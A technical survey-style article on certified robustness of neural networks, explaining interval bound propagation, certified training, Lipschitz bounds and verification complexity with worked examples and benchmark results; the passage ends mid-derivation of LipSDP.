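# Certified robustness of neural networks: intervals, Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing, and their limits for sequence models

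## What does it mean to certify a prediction?

Certified robustness is the study of proofs that a trained classifier will keep its answer when its input changes slightly. A certificate is such a proof, computed for one input. It covers every change up to a specified size, including changes that nobody has tested.

Research on certified predictions exists because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to see, so that a classifier gets them wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces their discovery to two groups working independently. Biggio and co-workers showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by solving a minimisation problem. Szegedy and co-workers found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and gave the phenomenon its name. Random noise seldom produces an adversarial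 example, but an attacker can find one with little computation, so testing a classifier on noisy inputs reveals little about its worst case.

### Logits, margins and allowed changes

A classifier here is a function that takes a list of n numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest logit. The margin is the highest logit minus the second highest, so logits of 2.1, 1.4 and −0.5 give a margin of 0.7. To change the answer, an attacker has to bring the margin down to zero. With only two classes, the logits can be replaced by a single score s, the difference between them. The sign of s gives the class, and its absolute value is the margin.

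Most networks in this literature alternate linear maps with the function relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit that applies this function is called a ReLU.

The perturbation set defines which changes to an input count as slight. It contains every changed input for which the guarantee must hold, usually all those within some distance ε of the original. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any one coordinate, so every coordinate can change by ε at once. In two dimensions, this set is a square with sides of 2ε. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, so a larger change in one coordinate leaves less room for changes in the others. In two dimensions, this set is a disc of radius ε.

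If none of an input's n coordinates changes by more than ε, the squared changes add up to at most nε², so the Euclidean length of the change is at most ε√n. An ℓ∞ ball of size ε therefore fits inside an ℓ2 ball of size ε√n. No smaller ℓ2 ball with the same center contains it, because its corners lie at exactly that distance. In the other direction, an ℓ2 ball of size ε already lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of size ε.

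The ℓ2 radius needed to cover a given ℓ∞ change grows with the square root of the number of input coordinates. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers per image, so the conversion factor is about 55. To cover an ℓ∞ change of 2/255, roughly 0.008 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of about 0.43. A text of 100 words, with 768 numbers per word, has 76,800 coordinates and a conversion factor of about 277.

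### Robust, certified and correct

A prediction is robust if the network assigns the same class to every input in the perturbation set, whether or not anyone knows this. It is certified once some method has proved it robust. A prediction is correct if it matches the true label.

Robustness and ease of certification are separate properties. Brau and colleagues point out that a network may be very hard to fool even though there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, because a formula gives the exact distance from an input to the nearest change of class, but those distances may be tiny. A certificate also does not show that a prediction is right, since a classifier that gives every input the same answer is perfectly robust and trivial to certify. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue at length in *Position* that a certificate does not show that a system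 is secure either.

A certification method can fail in two ways, by certifying too much or too little. It is sound if it never certifies a prediction that some allowed change would alter. It is complete if it certifies every prediction that is in fact robust. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, put the task as a minimisation: over all inputs x in the perturbation set, find the smallest value of

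logit of the predicted class at x − logit of a rival class at x.

If the minimum is positive for every rival, the prediction is robust. A method that computes the minimum exactly is both sound and complete. A method can instead compute a lower bound on the minimum. A positive bound for every rival also proves the prediction robust, but if a bound is negative, the input may be fragile or the bound may be too loose, and the method cannot determine which. Some methods are sound only up to a small probability of error that the user sets in advance, such as one in a thousand. The main example is randomized smoothing, which relies on random sampling.

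The certified radius is the size of the largest input change that a certificate covers. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies at that radius. If the method is sound, certified accuracy never exceeds the share of test inputs on which the network is both correct and robust at that radius.

### Why adversarial training gives no guarantee

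An attack errs in the opposite direction. Counting the test inputs that survive it overstates robustness, since a better attack might break more of them. The same weakness affects adversarial training, the best-known defence without proofs. For each training input, an attack searches the perturbation set for the change that raises the training loss most, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed input. But the search only approximates the worst change, so training lowers what Brau and colleagues describe as a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. The true worst-case loss can remain high even when this bound is low.

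A second gap lies between loss and error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that an attack which maximises the usual loss may fail to find a misclassification even when one exists. Suppose one allowed change leads the network to give the true class a probability of 0.40 and two rivals 0.30 each, while another gives the true class 0.45 and a single rival 0.55. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, which is 0.92 in the first case and 0.80 in the second. An attack that maximises this loss therefore selects the first change, which leaves the answer correct, and misses the second, which causes an error.

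Adversarial training can still produce robust networks. Li and colleagues note that exact methods, applied to networks small enough for them, can certify high robustness in models trained with strong defences of this kind, although most incomplete methods cannot certify the same models. An adversarially trained model may well be robust, but its training does not guarantee that it will withstand future attacks.

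### The price of an exact answer

A verifier that is both sound and complete would settle every case, but people accept less because exact verification can take too much computation. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm is fast in every case for any NP-complete problem, and a fast algorithm for one would yield fast algorithms for all of them.

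Their argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, is a list of clauses, each naming three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the question is whether some assignment makes at least one item in every clause true. Let each network input stand for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause with items q1, q2 and q3, one ReLU suffices to compute

1 − relu(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

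which is 1 if any item is true and 0 if none is. The sum over m clauses reaches m exactly when the assignment solves the puzzle. Further ReLUs rule out inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. Whoever can decide whether any input in the box from 0 to 1 drives the output that high can solve 3-SAT, and that box is itself an ℓ∞ ball, of size 0.5 around the point whose coordinates are all 0.5.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the original proof and repaired them, so the result stands. They also showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Their repair shows that the difficulty lies in choosing, for each ReLU, whether it passes its input on or outputs zero. Once these choices are fixed, the network is linear and a standard linear program solves the problem quickly, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations.

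According to Li and colleagues, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a constant fraction of the true radius unless P = NP. Restricting attention to networks with few inputs doesn't help much either. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under a standard assumption about the time needed to solve 3-SAT, plain enumeration is essentially the best possible method, and its running time has the number of inputs in the exponent. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports a result by Soltanalian that the problem stays hard after independent random noise is added to every weight, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently. This suggests that the difficulty isn't confined to a few unusual networks.

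The worst case is not typical, and verifiers have improved considerably. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, at a time when dedicated tools could handle 10 to 20 hidden units. By 2026 complete verifiers worked on convolutional image classifiers, though they did not always finish. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe six networks trained to be certifiable. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, had 1,000 seconds for each test image and ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000.

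Certified accuracy always depends on both the network and the verification method, including any time limit. Two of the six networks, which both classify CIFAR-10 images under ℓ∞ changes of 2/255, illustrate this. The narrower network has a standard accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of the images undecided. The wider has 85.37% and 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. If every undecided image were robust and correctly classified, the wider network's certified accuracy would rise to 74.61% and the narrower's to 72.62%. The narrower network's lead might therefore reflect the verifier's time limit more than the networks themselves.

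Sound but incomplete methods leave some robust inputs uncertified so that they can return an answer in reasonable time.

### When the input is a sequence

A recurrent classifier takes its input in steps x₁, x₂, …, x_T and carries a hidden state h, a vector that sums up what has come so far:

h_t = φ(A h_{t−1} + B x_t), with output s = C h_T.

A, B and C are matrices fixed by training, h₀ is zero, and φ is a simple function such as relu, applied to each coordinate. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) uses a toy case with one hidden unit, where φ is relu and every weight is 1. The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 produce the states 0.5, 2, 1 and 0.

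Substituting each state into the next removes the recurrence. For three steps,

s = C φ(A φ(A φ(B x₁) + B x₂) + B x₃).

This is an ordinary network with three layers, except that every layer has the same A and B and a new piece of the input enters at each one. Over T steps it has T layers. Everything in this section therefore applies to it, including the amount of computation that exact verification requires. With 100 hidden units and 100 steps, the network has 10,000 ReLUs. Jacoby and colleagues observe that real applications can run to hundreds of steps, which makes exact verification of the written-out network infeasible.

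Reusing the same weights or keeping the layers narrow does not make the problem easier in general. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study a ReLU block four units wide that is repeatedly applied to its own output, with the initial state as the only input. Deciding whether some starting point in a box reaches a forbidden region is NP-complete when every step adds to the size of the problem, and undecidable when the number of steps has no limit. The undecidable case does not arise for a classifier that stops after T steps. The proofs also rely on blocks built to simulate a computer, and trained networks may be much easier to verify. Still, the difficulty comes from the number of steps, and sequence models run for many steps.

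Text enters a sequence model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network represents each token by a vector, its embedding, and these vectors are the x_t above, so distances can be measured for text as they are for images. For example, in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, Thapliyal (2026) considers a toxic-text classifier when every coordinate of every embedding can move by up to a fixed amount. The classifier is a simple state-space model without φ, so its update is linear in the hidden state. Most points near a word's embedding are not the embedding of any word, so a guarantee about these points does not translate directly into one about changes of wording.

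### A small network to compare the methods

The methods in the following sections can all be tried on one network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

s(x) = relu(x1 + x2) − relu(x1 − x2) + 0.3,

where s > 0 means class 1. The input is (1, 0), at which s = 1 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.3, and each coordinate may change by up to 0.1.

Throughout the perturbation set, x1 is at least 0.9 and x2 lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least 0.8. Both ReLUs therefore pass their inputs on unchanged, x1 cancels, and the score is s = 2·x2 + 0.3. Its exact minimum over the set is 0.1, at x2 = −0.1, which is positive, so the prediction is robust. The score reaches zero only when x2 falls to −0.15, and the nearest such point to the original input is (1, −0.15), at an ℓ2 distance of 0.15.

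We will judge each method by how close it comes to these two numbers, a true minimum of 0.1 and a true radius of 0.15. A sound method can give a lower value than either, but never a higher one. A lower limit on s that is zero or below certifies nothing, even though the prediction is robust. An ℓ2 method can also settle the ℓ∞ question, but only if it certifies at least 94% of the true radius, because the smallest disc that contains the square of allowed changes has radius 0.1 × √2, about 0.141.

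## How do intervals carried through a network prove that its answer cannot change?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is one of the sound certification methods that need the least computation. It replaces every number in the network's computation with an interval containing all the values that number can take over the perturbation set. IBP computes each layer's intervals from the previous layer's. If the predicted class scores higher than every other class for all values in the final intervals, no perturbation in the set can change the network's answer.

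### The rules for one layer

A centre μ and a half-width r describe an interval, so [0.9, 1.1] has μ = 1 and r = 0.1. For an ℓ∞ ball of size ε, the centres are the original input's coordinates and every half-width is ε. The intervals therefore describe the perturbation set exactly at the input.

A linear layer computes Wx + b, and each of its outputs is a sum of terms W_ij·x_j plus a constant. If x_j moves by at most r_j, its term moves by at most |W_ij|·r_j. All the terms can push the output upwards at once, because an attacker can raise every x_j with a positive weight and lower every x_j with a negative one. The output intervals therefore have

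centre Wμ + b and half-width |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. An activation function that never decreases, such as relu, takes its lowest value at the lower end of an interval and its highest at the upper end. It turns [l, u] into [φ(l), φ(u)].

If the intervals entering a layer contain every reachable value, so do the intervals leaving it, which makes the whole chain sound. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, report that this takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. They also tighten the last step by subtracting one logit's row of the last weight matrix from the other's and bounding the difference directly, instead of bounding the two logits separately and comparing the limits. A change that raises both logits then partly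 cancels out.

### Half of the true radius on the small network

In the network from the previous section, the two hidden sums are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. At the input (1, 0) with ε = 0.1, each has centre 1 and half-width 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so both intervals are [0.8, 1.2]. Relu leaves them unchanged. The score subtracts the second unit from the first and adds 0.3, so its centre is 0.3 and its half-width is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. IBP therefore gives a lower limit of −0.1 and fails to certify the prediction, even though the true minimum is 0.1 and the prediction is robust.

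A score of −0.1 would require the first unit to be 0.8 while the second is 1.2. No input can produce both values, because the first requires x1 = 0.9 and the second requires x1 = 1.1. IBP misses this conflict because it keeps a separate interval for each unit, which doesn't record that both depend on x1. The pairs of hidden values that can occur form a diamond when plotted. IBP replaces the diamond with the surrounding square, which has twice the area, and the score of −0.1 comes from a corner of the square outside the diamond.

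For smaller ε, IBP computes a half-width of 4ε for the score, so it certifies the prediction only while ε is below 0.075. The true half-width is 2ε, so the true ℓ∞ radius is 0.15, twice what IBP certifies.

The error compounds with each layer, because each one puts a new box around a box that was already too large. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak et al., 2024) calculates this growth for linear layers that only rotate or reflect their input and so never enlarge a distance. A random layer of this kind with n units widens the intervals by a factor of about √(2n/π), which is about 8 for 100 units. Five such layers widen them by a factor of about 32,000, although five rotations in a row amount to a single rotation, for which a factor of 8 would be enough. The same growth can occur at every time step of a recurrent classifier.

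### Training a network that intervals can certify

As these calculations suggest, IBP is mostly useless for deep networks trained in the ordinary way. Gowal and colleagues instead used it during training, so that the weights could adapt to it. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev had already trained networks on propagated boxes in their system DiffAI, also from 2018. Gowal and colleagues changed the loss, added the tighter last step and introduced a schedule that made training stable.

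For each training input, they give the true class the lower limit of its logit and every other class its upper limit. No input in the perturbation set can produce a worse combination. The usual loss, computed on these worst-case logits, is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training works with a lower bound. The full training loss is a mixture:

κ × loss on the ordinary logits + (1 − κ) × loss on the worst-case logits.

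Training starts with κ = 1 and slowly lowers it, typically to 1/2. Meanwhile, ε rises gradually from zero, where the two losses are equal, to its target. Gowal and colleagues found this gradual increase necessary, probably because an untrained network's intervals are so wide at full ε that the worst-case logits reflect little except that width.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 rose from a previous best of 80.68% to 91.95%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it rose from 21.78% to 32.04%. For a small MNIST network, one training pass through the data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for the leading certified method of the time. This speed allowed a first attempt at ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.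 The network reached 15.96% standard accuracy and only 6.13% certified accuracy at ε = 1/255.

Intervals are nearly useless on an ordinary network, but they come surprisingly close to an exact answer on a network trained with them. Gowal and colleagues rechecked the trained networks with an exact solver, allowing it ten minutes per image. For the CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, IBP alone certified 31.56% of the images and the solver certified 32.04%. The match is poorer at small ε. At 2/255, the figures were 44.12% and 50.02%.

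### Why training makes the intervals tighter

Two networks can give identical scores and yet suit IBP very differently. Everywhere in the perturbation set of the running example, its score equals

2·relu(x2 + 1) − 1.7.

In this version the single hidden unit lies in [0.9, 1.1] and the score in [0.1, 0.5], so IBP finds the exact minimum. The original network sends x1 through two units and cancels it at the end, while the rewritten one never uses x1. Both networks have the same ordinary loss on the perturbation set. The worst-case loss computed from IBP's bounds is higher for the original, so training to minimize that loss favours weights like those of the rewritten network.

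Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, worked this out for deep linear networks, which are networks with no activation functions. Such a network multiplies its input by L matrices in turn, and for input half-widths r the output half-widths are

true: |W_L ⋯ W_1| r
IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W_1| r.

A path leads from one input through one unit in each layer to one output, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. The true half-width adds up all the path weights between an input and an output before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative paths cancel. IBP takes the absolute value of each path weight before adding them, so the paths cannot cancel.

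Mao and colleagues define tightness, τ, as the true half-width divided by the IBP half-width. IBP is exact when τ is 1, and its intervals are far too wide when τ is near 0. The running example behaves as a linear network within its perturbation set, so both half-widths can be computed from the path weights. The two paths from x1 to the score have weights 1 and −1, which sum to 0 in the true calculation, but IBP adds their absolute values and gets 2. The two paths from x2 both have weight 1, so they add 2 in each calculation. Multiplying the totals, 2 and 4, by the perturbation radius of 0.1 gives a true half-width of 0.2 and an IBP half-width of 0.4, so τ = 0.5.

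For a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact on every box if and only if, between each input and each output, no two paths have weights of opposite sign. Networks without negative weights meet this condition, and so do some others, but it is very restrictive. If all the weights in a network are nonzero, four paths connect any two inputs to any two outputs through a given hidden unit. The product of the four path weights is positive, because each of the four layer weights appears in it twice. If IBP is exact, each path weight has the same sign as the corresponding entry of the product matrix W₂W₁. Those four entries therefore also have a positive product, so any three of their signs determine the fourth.

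In a network with ten inputs and ten outputs, therefore, only 19 of the 100 signs in the product matrix are free. Even the simple task of computing x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 violates the condition, because its signs are +, +, + and −. No two-layer linear network with all weights nonzero can compute these two outputs and have exact intervals. Setting some weights to zero avoids the conflict, but it reserves hidden units for particular outputs.

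At the start of training, with random weights and 500 hidden units, the tightness τ is only about 0.056 for two linear layers, and it falls exponentially as layers are added. Shrinking all the weights narrows the intervals but leaves τ unchanged, since the true range shrinks by the same factor. Mao and colleagues prove that a small training step that lowers the extra loss due to ε does not, to first order, lower τ. The proof assumes, among other things, that the ratio between true and IBP widths is the same for every input and output, which may not hold in real networks.

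Their experiments on ReLU networks provide more direct evidence. They measured tightness close to each input, where each ReLU either always passes its input on or always outputs zero. As they trained a small image network with larger and larger ε, IBP training raised tightness to as much as 0.98, whereas adversarial training hardly changed it. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, an adversarially trained network had a tightness of 0.001 and a standard accuracy of 81.2%, compared with 0.803 and 63.0% for the IBP-trained network. The sign restrictions are a plausible explanation for the lost accuracy, since they limit what the network can compute.

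The tightness of the bounds also affects which network shape works best. Adding layers beyond seven lowered certified accuracy even on the training images, while widening the layers kept raising it.

### The paradox of certified training

Linear bounds retain the information about shared inputs that intervals lose, because they limit each unit by linear functions of the input. On a given network they usually certify many more predictions than IBP, so training with them might be expected to give better networks. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network with several kinds of bounds, each time certifying at ε = 0.3.

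| Bounds used in training | Tightness score | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The tightness score here measures how much each method certifies, over a range of ε, on one fixed network trained in the ordinary way, so a higher score means tighter bounds. It is a different measure from τ. IBP has by far the lowest score but the best result after training.

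If one method's bounds are at least as tight as another's on every network, it can certify any weights the other can, so its best achievable certified accuracy is at least as high. hBox's bounds are provably at least as tight as IBP's, yet training with hBox gave the worse network, so gradient descent must have failed to find the better weights.

Earlier papers had suggested that tight bounds constrain the network too much or make optimisation difficult, without saying which feature of the bounds was responsible. Jovanović and colleagues identify two. The first is discontinuity. If the input to a ReLU can be negative or positive, CROWN uses a line as the lower bound on the ReLU. The line is the constant 0 if the negative end of the interval is further from zero, and the input itself if the positive end is. For the interval [−1, 0.99] it uses 0, so the unit's lower limit is 0. For [−1, 1.01]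 it uses the input, and the limit drops to −1. A tiny change in a weight can therefore make the loss jump, and the gradient just before the jump does not reflect it. The IBP lower limit is 0 for both intervals.

The second feature is sensitivity. With some bounds, the loss bends sharply as the weights change, so a gradient step that looks good locally may increase the loss. Jovanović and colleagues show that CROWN, CROWN-IBP (R) and hBox are discontinuous. DeepZ is not among them, so sensitivity has to explain its poor result. The team also tried to repair existing bounds, but removing one defect often made another worse, which makes it hard to test either explanation separately. Together, though, the two fit the table much better than tightness does.

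### Mixing attacks with intervals

IBP training produces networks that are easy to certify but inaccurate, while verifiers can hardly certify the accurate networks that adversarial training produces. The best recent methods lie between the two and don't require the training loss to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The final guarantee still holds because a sound verifier checks the trained network over the whole perturbation set.

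SABR, introduced by Müller and co-workers in 2022, first runs an attack to find a damaging input within the perturbation set. It then propagates only a much smaller box around that input, with half-width λε. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary IBP training, and λ = 0 gives adversarial training. Mao and colleagues found that the size of the propagated box largely determines the trained network's tightness, τ. In their comparison at 2/255, SABR lowered τ from 0.803 to 0.182 and raised certified accuracy from 51.3% to 57.7%. At 8/255, it left τ at 0.950 and raised certified accuracy only from 31.0% to 31.2%.

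MTL-IBP, by De Palma and co-workers, trains on a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss, with the weight fixed in advance.

Published comparisons between such methods are unreliable because research groups use different training schedules and verifiers. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main methods on one architecture, tuned each carefully and certified all the networks with MN-BaB, a verifier that combines linear bounds with a search over the states of individual ReLUs. Their CIFAR-10 results are below, with standard accuracy first and certified accuracy second in each pair.

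| Training method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.67% / about 0% | 78.71% / about 0% |
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% |

The zeros for adversarial training are estimates based on the first ten images, none of which the verifier could certify in 1,000 seconds per image. Training without any defence reached 91.27% standard accuracy on the same architecture.

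At 2/255, mixing in attacks improved plain IBP by more than eight points of certified accuracy and eleven of standard accuracy. At 8/255, it added almost six points of standard accuracy but only 0.13 points of certified accuracy. The newer methods therefore hardly improved on IBP's guarantees at the larger radius in this benchmark. CROWN-IBP, which uses linear bounds for the final output, does better than IBP at 2/255 but worse at 8/255, so the paradox does not hold uniformly either.

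Part of the apparent progress since 2018 came from poor tuning of the older method, IBP. At 2/255, careful tuning raised IBP three points above its published figure and raised MTL-IBP just over one point above its own.

A better verifier would close little of the remaining gap. The MTL-IBP network at 2/255 withstood strong attacks on 67.69% of the images. Its true robust accuracy cannot be higher than that, so perfect verification would add at most 3.3 points to the certified 64.41%. The rest of the gap comes from the network and its training. The narrower CIFAR-10 network from the 2026 verification competition has since exceeded MTL-IBP by 1.6 points of certified accuracy and 4.7 points of standard accuracy at the same radius. That result comes from a different architecture and verifier, so it can't be compared directly with the table, but it suggests slow progress.

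### Do intervals impose a ceiling of their own?

Certified accuracies this low raise the question of whether any network could do well under IBP. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) shows that such networks exist. For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network that approximates f closely even under IBP. On every box in the region, the lower end of the network's IBP output interval is within δ of the minimum of f, and the upper end is within δ of the maximum.

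The construction cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each. Each small network clips its output, so its interval stays within its slice. Only two slices can then contribute error at each end of the output interval, which keeps the error at each end within δ. If a classifier's margin stays above δ throughout a perturbation set, IBP will certify the corresponding network on that set.

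Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved an apparently opposite result in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. They place three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, and give the middle one a different class from the other two. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so an ordinary ReLU network can be robust at all three for every ε below 1. However, IBP cannot certify any single ReLU network, whatever its size, at all three points for every such ε.

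The following family of networks, with t between 0 and 1, illustrates both results:

f(x) = 1 − [relu(x − t) + relu(−x − t)] / (1 − t).

The score is 1 at x = 0, falls to 0 at x = −1 and x = 1, and is negative at x = −2 and x = 2. The true radius is therefore 1 at −2, 0 and 2. Around x = 0, IBP's bounds allow both ReLUs to be large at once, although the first needs a large positive x and the second a large negative one, so IBP certifies this point only for ε below (1 + t)/2. This limit is 0.5 for t = 0, 0.95 for t = 0.9 and 0.995 for t = 0.99. Better weights can bring it as close to 1 as desired, but cannot make it equal 1.

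The general proof assumes, for contradiction, that some network succeeds for every ε below 1. Its score is then positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it is 0 at −1 and at 1. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network has the same value at two points, the IBP output for some smaller interval strictly between them contains that value. The IBP output for some interval strictly inside (−1, 1) therefore contains 0. For some ε below 1, the perturbation set around the middle point includes this interval, so IBP cannot certify the point at that ε, which contradicts the assumption.

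The two theorems are compatible because Baader and colleagues fix a tolerance first and then find a network for it, while Mirman and colleagues require one network to work for every ε up to the point where neighbouring perturbation sets touch. For any single ε below 1, the margin can stay above some positive δ, and a suitable network exists. As ε approaches the point where the sets touch, the margin shrinks to zero and drops below any δ fixed in advance.

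Mirman and colleagues seem to overstate their theorem when they present it as an explanation for the gap between certified and standard accuracy. A benchmark fixes ε, and unless the perturbation sets of images from different classes touch at that size, the approximation theorem guarantees that some network exists that IBP can certify on every image. The 35% certified accuracy at 8/255 then has to come from networks that are too small, training that fails to find the right weights, or poor generalisation to new images.

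A second theorem by Mirman and colleagues applies only to networks with one hidden layer. Suppose points lie 2 apart on a line, their classes alternate, and the network outputs exactly 1 and −1 at them in turn. For a radius α of at most 1, IBP cannot certify any such network on all the points once there are 2/α + 5 of them, rounded up. At a radius of 0.5, nine points are enough, even though neighbouring perturbation sets are 1 apart. One hidden layer is always enough to make a network robust, so the extra depth is needed only for the interval proof. Mirman and colleagues also cite a result by Wang and co-workers that converting an arbitrary network into one that intervals can analyse is NP-hard, so finding suitable weights may be intractable in general.

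## How does a limit on a network's sensitivity certify its answers?

Interval bound propagation follows one perturbation set through the network. A Lipschitz certificate instead uses a single number for the whole network, its Lipschitz constant L, which is the largest factor by which the network can increase the distance between two inputs. If L is small and the margin at an input is large, no small change to that input can reduce the margin to zero.

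### The certificate and its proof

Let F(x) be the vector of logits at x, and suppose that for every pair of inputs

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. Take an input x with predicted class y, and let j be any rival class. Moving x by δ changes the logits by some vector d, whose length is at most L·‖δ‖. The lead of y over j changes by d_y − d_j. Among vectors of a given length, this difference is greatest when d_y and d_j are equal and opposite and all other entries are zero, and it then equals √2·‖d‖. The lead therefore shrinks by at most √2·L·‖δ‖, and the class cannot change while

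‖δ‖ < margin / (√2·L).

A two-class network with a single score s has a certified radius of |s|/L, without the √2, because a perturbation δ changes s by at most L·‖δ‖.

If a network with L = 1 outputs the logits 2.1, 1.4 and −0.5, the radius is 0.7/√2, about 0.495. Once L is known, the radius can be computed from one ordinary pass through the network.

The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to L. Dividing every logit by ten divides both by ten and leaves the radius unchanged, so a large margin is not evidence of robustness by itself. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56, a 56-layer image network, had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

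### The true radius on the small network

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the layer stretches any vector. ReLU has constant 1, since it never increases the difference between two numbers. When one function feeds into another, the constant of the combined function is at most the product of their constants, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper limit on L.

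In the running example, the first layer sends (x1, x2) to (x1 + x2, x1 − x2). The squared length of the result is 2(x1² + x2²), so the layer stretches every vector by a factor of √2. The last layer subtracts one hidden unit from the other, a map that also has norm √2, so L ≤ √2 · √2 = 2. The certified radius at (1, 0) is therefore 0.3/2 = 0.15, which is the true distance to the nearest change of class.

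This radius exceeds the 0.141 needed to cover the square of allowed ℓ∞ changes, so the certificate also proves the case that IBP could not. Its lower limit on the score in the square is 0.3 − 2 × 0.141, or about 0.017. This is below the true minimum of 0.1 because the disc also contains points outside the square.

### Why the product of norms is usually too large

A network with one input shows what can go wrong:

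relu(x) + relu(−x) = |x|.

The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, but multiplying the layer norms of a ReLU network that computes it can give a bound of 2. The first layer sends x to (x, −x), and the second adds the two units after the ReLU. Each layer has norm √2. The bound is loose because the first layer only produces vectors along (1, −1), while the second stretches vectors most along (1, 1).

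Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, analyse this misalignment for deeper networks. The product is exact only if each activation turns the direction that the previous layer stretches most into the direction that the next layer stretches most. ReLU can only keep coordinates or set them to zero, so it seldom does this. If the layers are wide and each has a single dominant direction, chosen at random, the product overestimates the network's sensitivity by a factor of about π at every activation. Five linear layers have four activations between them, so the factor is about π⁴, or nearly 100. This is an idealised case, since the layers of a trained network are not independent and may stretch several directions strongly.

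The overestimate in a trained network can be far greater. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) computed the product for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and got a limit on the order of ten million. The steepest changes they found in a search close to the test images averaged about 96.

The product was exact in the running example because both ReLUs can be on at once and the first layer stretches all directions equally, so its maximum stretch applies even to the direction the next layer stretches most. Lipschitz-constrained networks are built mainly from matrices that stretch all directions equally.

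### Measuring the constant of a given network

A ReLU network is linear on each region where the same ReLUs are on, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm over all these regions. The running example has gradient (0, 2) where both ReLUs are on and a gradient of length √2 where only one is, so L is exactly 2. In general, there are too many regions to check. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a network with two linear layers.

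They also proposed a tighter estimate, SeqLip, which splits the network between consecutive layers and looks for the worst ReLU settings at each split separately. With up to 20 units in a layer, a computer can try every setting. For larger layers they use a greedy search, which came within 1% of the optimum wherever they could check it. But if the search misses the worst setting, the constant it gives is too small to be used in a proof.

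LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, avoids searching by using an inequality that every ReLU obeys. If a ReLU's input changes by a, its output changes by some b that lies between 0 and a, so b(a − b) ≥ 0. Now choose a weight λ_i ≥ 0 for each hidden unit and look for a number ρ such that

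(output change)² + 2·Σ λ_i b_i(a_i − b_i) ≤ ρ · (input change)²

for every input change and all values of the b_i. The sum is never negative for a real network, so dropping it leaves L ≤ √ρ.

For |x|, let the input change by c. The two hidden inputs change by c and −c, and with both weights equal to 1 the left side becomes

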